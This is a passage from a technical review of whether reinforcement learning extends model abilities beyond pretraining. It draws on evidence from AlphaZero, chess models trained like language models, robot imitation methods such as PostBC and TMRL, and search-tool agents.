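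Another DELTA experiment tested transfer by asking a model to write programs that predict where a ball will be as it bounces inside a moving or rotating container. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen on six basic versions, each with one complication, such as gravity or a second ball. The model then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications, up from almost none. Transfer was far better than between mathematical skills in *OMEGA*, perhaps because a program can handle two complications with two separate pieces of code. With faster balls and tighter containers, success fell to between 15% and 50% at medium difficulty and below 10% on hard problems. The model almost never solved cases in which the ball repeats the same path forever, which seem to require noticing a symmetry that the training problems didn't involve.

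A weak checker lets errors accumulate. In the example with ten blocks, suppose the checker also accepts 10% of wrong end states. About 9% of accepted blocks are then wrong, and only 39% of the ten-block chains are right throughout, even though every block passed. The problem is worse when successes are rare. If the model gets a block right in 1% of attempts and the checker accepts 1% of wrong ones, half of the accepted blocks are wrong. Training on them teaches the model errors along with solutions, and it carries those errors into the next stage. A checker that is reliable enough for problems the model often solves may therefore be too unreliable for the hard ones the curriculum is meant to reach.

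## Evidence from chess, robots and tool-using agents

In a board game, the rules decide who has won, so the reward is always correct. There are also fewer actions to explore, since a chess player usually has around 30 legal moves while a language model may choose from 100,000 tokens. A robot can learn from a movement that is slightly off, and an agent with a search tool can look up facts it does not know. RL might therefore get further beyond its starting policy in these settings than it does on written mathematics.

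### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo, in 2016, in two stages much like those of a language model. A network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved through RL by playing against earlier versions of itself. The RL network beat the imitating network in about 80% of games, but AlphaGo's search worked better when the imitating network, rather than the RL network, suggested the moves to examine. The developers attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on a single best one. Yue and colleagues later found a similar trade-off in language models, where RL improved results with one attempt per problem but worsened them with hundreds.

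In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. RL can go far beyond a very weak starting policy, but AlphaZero had advantages that a language model trained with GRPO lacks.

Before each move, AlphaZero searches through hundreds of continuations, guided by its neural network's move probabilities and estimate of who is winning. Training then makes the network more likely to pick the moves the search ranked highly. The network therefore learns from stronger play than it could produce without search, whereas a model trained with GRPO learns only from its own unaided attempts.

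Self-play also avoids groups in which every attempt fails. When a player faces a copy of itself, one of them wins unless the game is drawn, so even random play produces some wins to learn from. The opponent improves along with the player, which keeps the difficulty about right.

Finally, the small number of legal moves makes random exploration practical. During training, AlphaZero replaces a quarter of the network's probability at the current position with random noise. With 30 legal moves, the noise gives each move about 0.8% on average. The same noise would give each token in a language model's 100,000-token vocabulary an average of 0.00025%.

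### Chess trained like a language model

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models in the same stages as a language model, without a search program or self-play. This makes it possible to see what a small set of actions achieves by itself. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, writing each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. SFT then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used GRPO on chess puzzles, with groups of eight attempts and a reward only if every move of the solution was right. The main RL experiments covered four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

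RL steadily raised pass@1 at all four sizes. Pass@16 rose for the smallest model but stayed almost flat for the larger ones, and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often improved pass@16 more than spending the same amount of compute on RL. A small set of actions and a perfect checker were therefore not enough to reproduce AlphaZero's results, although these experiments were also much less ambitious, with only one accepted solution per puzzle and RL runs of at most 5,000 steps.

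### Correct moves that were nearly absent

Chess makes it possible to see where the probability went, because one can list every legal move. Shen and colleagues estimated each move's probability before and after RL by averaging over 128 written lines of reasoning per puzzle. They then sorted the changes into categories, including these three:

| Change | Correct move before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
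| Ground-truth amplification | Among the three likeliest moves | Still among them, and more likely |
| Tail discovery | Outside the top three, with a probability below 5% | Among the top three |
| Wrong-mode amplification | Outside the top three | Still outside, while the model's favourite wrong move becomes more likely |

On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified correct moves the model already favoured. As the puzzles got harder, RL more often raised the probability of correct moves the model had considered unlikely (tail discovery), but it also more often amplified wrong moves the model already favoured (wrong-mode amplification). In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the correct move the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial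 share.

These two effects can nearly cancel out in pass@16. Suppose a model gives the correct move a 4% chance in each of two one-move puzzles, so it solves each within 16 attempts 48% of the time. If RL raises the chance to 50% in one puzzle and lowers it to 0.5% in the other, average pass@1 rises from 4% to 25%. Average pass@16 rises only from 48% to 54%, because within 16 attempts the model almost always solves the first puzzle but solves the second only 8% of the time.

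Tail discovery is weaker evidence of new abilities than its name suggests. A move with a 4% probability appears at least once in 28% of groups of eight samples, so ordinary RL could easily find and reinforce it. Other moves in the category may have started with far lower probabilities, but the 5% threshold doesn't distinguish them from moves like this one. A move can also enter the top three without becoming the model's first choice.

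The better evidence for learning is that the test puzzles used positions absent from pretraining, SFT and RL. RL could not have rewarded the correct move in those positions, so the model must have applied something it learned from other puzzles. This fits the view that practice on some problems can make rare steps more likely on others. But the detailed analysis covers only one 50-million-parameter model, so the balance between good and bad changes may differ in other models.

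Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL had only exaggerated the model's existing preferences, as it would if it raised all move probabilities to the same power and rescaled them. The best-fitting power was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the policies before and after RL. Allowing a separate power for each position accounted for about half of the difference in a typical case. So RL did more than increase the probability of moves that were already the most likely. This doesn't rule out the pure sharpening that Wu and colleagues describe, which can make a rare move more likely than a common one if the rare move is correct.

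After RL, the models' written reasoning also included more alternatives and better moves, but it did not look further ahead. In puzzles that required the 50-million-parameter model to find at least four moves of its own, few of its attempts contained all four correct moves, even after 1,000 steps. AlphaZero's search program is built to look ahead, while these models had to learn to do so from a reward given only after a complete solution.

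### Pretraining and the speed of improvement

Shen and colleagues ran RL from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining. Over the range they tested, a model's pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty roughly followed

score = R + B × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where C is the computing spent on RL, C₀ is a fixed reference amount and R is the score at that amount. Each tenfold increase in RL computing therefore adds B to the score.

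Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher R (rank correlation up to 0.99 in absolute value). B grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84) and depended less on model size. Pretraining thus predicted both how well a model did after a given amount of RL and how quickly it was improving. The formula also predicted held-out runs fairly well, with a typical error of about two percentage points.

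In the second result, B may partly measure how far along its learning curve a model is, rather than how well it learns. Scores under RL usually follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. A poorly pretrained model may improve slowly because it is still near the bottom, and could speed up later.

Ten runs of the 20-million-parameter model were long enough to estimate where the curve would level off. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with better pretraining. This pattern is more direct support for the view that pretraining decides how far RL can go, although it concerns first-attempt accuracy and a very small model. AlphaZero had no pretraining to set such a ceiling, so any ceiling of this kind comes from the training method rather than from chess.

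The pattern may extend to mathematics. Across 14 checkpoints of a language model with about 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, those with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster. This test also measured only pass@1, so it cannot show whether more pretraining helps RL solve problems the model would otherwise never solve.

### Actions that imitation loses

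A robot usually starts by imitating demonstrations, a method called behavioural cloning. If the demonstrations are few, the robot may never see an action that it will need. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, made this precise with a measure called demonstrator action coverage. A policy π has coverage γ if, in every state s and for every action a,

π(a | s) ≥ γ × π_demo(a | s)

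where π_demo is the policy of the person or program giving the demonstrations. If γ is 0.1, an action that the demonstrator takes 20% of the time must have a probability of at least 2%. The policy then needs at most ten times as many tries as the demonstrator to produce any given action. This is the same idea as the coverage coefficient of Foster and colleagues, except that it compares the policy with a demonstrator and not with the best policy that RL could reach.

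If a demonstrator approaches a cup from the left 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that none of ten demonstrations with the cup will show that approach. A policy that copies the observed frequencies will then give approaching from the left a probability of zero.

If the robot practises only by running this policy, it will never try the missing action. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that on some tasks, when demonstrations are too few, this happens at least half the time and leaves the robot unable to match its demonstrator. More practice does not help, because tasks that differ only in the result of the missing action look identical to the robot. The zero-probability theorem applies exactly in this case. A neural network will often still give the missing action a tiny probability, but a robot may have only a hundred practice runs to find it.

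Adding a little random noise everywhere could help the robot find the lost action, but it also disturbs the robot in situations where the demonstrations already show clearly what to do. To keep performance close to that of plain imitation, the noise has to be so small that the robot may take a very long time to find the action.

### Adding variety where the demonstrations are thin

Posterior Behavioral Cloning, or PostBC, adds variety only where the robot has reason to be unsure. With a finite list of actions, its main ingredient is the estimate

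(n_a + 1) / (n + A)

where n is the number of demonstrations that pass through a state, n_a is the number that take action a there, and A is the number of possible actions. With five actions and ten demonstrations, an action that nobody took gets a probability of 1 in 15. With 1,000 demonstrations, it gets only 1 in 1,005, because its absence now means more.

PostBC mixes this estimate with the ordinary imitation policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture has the same performance guarantee as imitation, up to a constant, and a coverage of roughly 1/(A + H), where H is the number of steps in the task. No method with that guarantee can have coverage much above 1/A, so PostBC is close to optimal when the task has few steps relative to the number of actions.

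Real robot movements are continuous, so the practical version of PostBC trains many small predictors on random resamplings of the demonstrations. Where the predictors disagree, PostBC adds more noise to the demonstrated movements before the policy learns to imitate them.

In one set of simulated tests, the robot learned from its practice runs to estimate how good each action was. It then sampled several actions from the unchanged policy at every step and took the one with the highest estimate. The table gives average success on 16 kitchen tasks.

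| Pretraining | No practice | 1,000 practice runs | 2,000 practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Same amount of noise everywhere | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| PostBC | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The policies performed about equally well before practice, so a better start does not explain the gap. The advantage was smaller on three simpler simulated tasks, and on one of them it was only about two points after 2,000 runs.

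Another experiment tested whether variety helped by making the practice runs more informative or by providing better actions to choose from. On a simulated lifting task, the robot succeeded 68% of the time when plain imitation supplied both the practice runs and the final options for actions. Using PostBC only for the final options raised this to 83%, while using it for both gave 81%. PostBC therefore helped here by making good actions available rather than by collecting more informative practice, which is unusually direct evidence that coverage was the obstacle.

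The tests on a real robot arm were much smaller. Wagenmaker and colleagues gave each policy ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, let it practice 100 times per task, and then tested it 20 times.

| Task | Imitation before and after | PostBC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put the corn in the pot | 3 → 5 of 20 | 7 → 13 of 20 |
| Pick up a banana | 2 → 10 of 20 | 4 → 16 of 20 |

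If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a final difference as large as the one for the corn about 2.5% of the time, and one as large as the one for the banana about 10% of the time. These results agree with the simulations but would not be convincing on their own. The training method used here also leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the results show that a policy with a wider range of movements gives RL more to select from, not that RL taught the policy new movements. In simulation, PostBC also helped with a method that does change the weights, roughly halving the practice needed to reach 75% success on one task.

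### Borrowing actions from other situations

PostBC widens the range of movements around what the demonstrator did, which is little use if the robot needs a completely different movement. It can also make the robot jitter, because the noise at one moment is independent of the noise at the next. *TMRL* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the policy's observations instead of its actions.

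During pretraining, the policy learns to act on inputs blurred by different amounts, and it also receives the amount of blur as an input. When the input is clear, the policy imitates the demonstrations for that situation. When the input is slightly blurred, it can't distinguish between similar situations and may use actions from any of them. When the input is completely blurred, it may use any action in the training data. In RL, the pretrained policy stays fixed while a second policy learns how much blur to apply at each step and which of the possible actions to steer towards.

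A real robot arm had to put a sausage in a pot, but its pretrained policy reached for a carrot almost every time. TMRL learned to blur the view at first, which let the robot reach for the sausage. It then reduced the blur once the robot had picked up the sausage, because the policy could already put things in the pot. On this and two other real tasks, TMRL succeeded nearly every time after less than an hour of practice on each, while a similar method without the blur learned almost nothing.

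A simulated cube task tests the coverage limit more directly. Hong and colleagues started the robot from positions outside the training data and measured how often at least one of K attempts succeeded. Plain imitation and PostBC never succeeded at any K tested, while the blurred policy sometimes succeeded even before RL. TMRL then reached a success rate of nearly 100%, about three times that of the best alternative.

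RL from the ordinary policy mostly failed here, as the coverage limit predicts. TMRL overcame this limit by changing how the robot explored. The useful actions were already in the training data, but in other situations. The result supports the idea of building new solutions from familiar pieces, though pretraining had to supply those pieces. Reusing actions this way can be dangerous, since an action that is safe in one situation may be unsafe in another. Hong and colleagues say the method would need a safeguard, such as a filter on unsafe actions, before anyone could rely on it.

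### A push that nobody demonstrated

A better-known example of a robot learning a new behavior comes from *SimpleVLA-RL*, a 2025 system that uses outcome rewards to train robot policies pretrained on images, language and movement. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. All the demonstrations showed it grasping the can, lifting it and putting it down. After RL, the robot sometimes pushed the can into place instead. The reward depended only on where the can ended up, so the robot wasn't penalized for using the easier method.

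The developers call this "pushcut", and it is a clear case of RL finding a strategy absent from the demonstrations. But the starting policy may have sometimes pushed the can by accident. A robot that misses its grasp can easily nudge the can, and RL could have reinforced a nudge that ended in the right place. Counting pushes in several thousand attempts before RL would help settle this. The same system made no progress on tasks where its starting policy never succeeded, so it still needed a first success to learn from.

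### A search agent with more attempts and more searches

An agent with a search tool can fail because it has too few attempts or because it can't look up enough in each one. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measure the effect of both limits with pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds with the tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer each question by searching ten paragraphs, only two of which contained the evidence.

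The hardest questions ask for facts such as the nationality of a film's director. In principle, the agent must first find out who the director is and then search for that person. The table gives results on 100 such questions, with up to five searches per attempt.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
| After SFT | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73% |
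| After RL | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |

RL made the agent slightly worse when it had one attempt but better when it had many, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent can do but made it somewhat less reliable.

The evidence for an expansion is weak. At 64 attempts, the RL agent solved five questions that the base agent had not and failed one that the base agent had solved. Two equally good agents would show a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. A checkpoint saved 150 steps earlier solved 78 questions, one more than the base agent. The base agent could also fail a question 64 times and still have a success rate of up to 4.6% on it, so 64 failures do not support the claim that such questions lie beyond it "at any sampling budget".

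The pattern could come from more varied behaviour, but not from sharpening alone, which never lowers pass@1. In 64 attempts at a question, the base agent used an average of 40 different search sequences and the RL agent used 46. Raising the base agent's sampling temperature might have a similar effect, but Zhai and colleagues sampled every model at 0.7 and leave other temperatures to future work.

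The comparison with SFT is stronger. The RL agent solved nine questions that the SFT agent failed, and failed only one that the SFT agent solved. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. SFT also cut the number of different search sequences from 40 to 15. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, since both methods used the same 200 training questions. But SFT trained on one worked solution per question, built from a fixed template for each of the two question types, while RL learned from about 16,000 attempts. The result therefore shows that copying a few uniform solutions can narrow an agent's behaviour, but not that SFT always does so. On questions that compare two things, where the agent can search for each separately, SFT solved three more questions than the base model at 64 attempts.

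### What the retrieved text supplies

If RL had mainly taught the agent to chain searches together, its lead should grow when it can make more of them. With 64 attempts per question, it does not:

| Searches allowed | Base model | After SFT | After RL | RL's lead over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 20% | 9% | 6 points |
| 1 | 67% | 54% | 71% | 4 points |
| 2 | 76% | 72% | 80% | 4 points |
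| 3 | 76% | 75% | 78% | 2 points |
| 5 | 77% | 73% | 81% | 4 points |

Nearly all of the agent's success comes from access to the text. One search raises the base model's score from 3% to 67%, a far larger change than any from training. This also means that most of these questions do not require two searches. With only ten paragraphs to search, the model may find the second piece of evidence directly, and it may already know or be able to guess the first.

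Part of RL's lead could come from answering more often, which can raise a score without adding any ability to connect facts. Without any searches, the base model answered only 6% of the comparison questions correctly in 64 attempts, while the RL agent answered 24% and the SFT agent 67%. Many of these questions name two candidates, so a guess would often be right, but the base model probably kept trying to search and rarely gave an answer.

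Zhai and colleagues examined the five questions that only the RL agent solved. In each, the base agent found the first piece of evidence but then repeated its first search, asked for too much detail or picked out the wrong name. The RL agent copied the right name directly into its next search. They also found that the RL agent's searches were more predictable to the base model than its reasoning was, which suggests that the reasoning had changed more.

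Their explanation is that RL shifts probability among strategies the base model already has, towards those that more often lead to a correct answer, which is very close to the sharpening view. They therefore disagree with Yue and colleagues mainly about whether RL can help a model solve more questions within 64 attempts, and less about what RL does to the policy.

### Larger agents and longer searches

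*KARL* tests a much larger model on harder questions. The software company Databricks started from GLM 4.5 Air, which has about 106 billion parameters, and allowed up to 200 steps per question. Databricks reports that the agent succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 37.2% of the training questions that the base model had failed 16 times. RL did not use these questions, so any real improvement on them must have come from practice on others.

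The base model would have solved some of these problems without any training if it had been sampled again. When Labiad and colleagues retested an untrained model on problems it had failed, it solved some of them. Measuring how many of the successes here are of this kind would require a second sample from the base model.

The developers also trained a version of the agent to write reports from medical papers, and graded each report by how many of the required facts it contained. After three rounds of RL, one attempt scored as well as the best of eight from the base model, and the best of two beat the best of 16. They take this as evidence that RL went beyond sharpening. But the scores would improve just as much if RL had only made the base model's good reports about eight times as frequent, just as ProRL's results on BoxNet looked like existing solutions becoming 32 times more frequent. Sixteen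 attempts are too few to show whether RL did more than that.

There is better evidence about what the agent learned. Long searches do not fit in the model's memory, so the agent must repeatedly summarise what it has found. The developers let one model search and another write the summaries, and measured the share of questions answered correctly:

| Model that searches | Base model summarises | Trained model summarises |
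|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 54% |
| Trained model | 46% | 57% |

Changing the model that searches added 2 or 3 points, while changing the one that summarises added 10 or 11. Most of the improvement therefore came from better judgement about what to keep. RL rewarded only the final answer, and the summaries improved because good answers depended on them.

RL made the agent better at using the evidence it found, so retrieved text alone can't explain the gain either. On 87 questions for which the base model and two successive versions of the agent all found every necessary document, accuracy rose from 53% for the base model to 64% and then 71% for the two agent versions.

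The trained agents also stopped searching sooner. Many of the base model's failures came after 150 to 200 steps of searching, and RL training led to success on more than a fifth of these questions. In one case the base model used all 200 steps without finding the answer, while the trained agent found it at step 155. The step limit may therefore make some questions look impossible for the base model when it is only too slow, as token limits do in mathematics. Giving the base model more steps on the questions it failed would show how many it could already solve.
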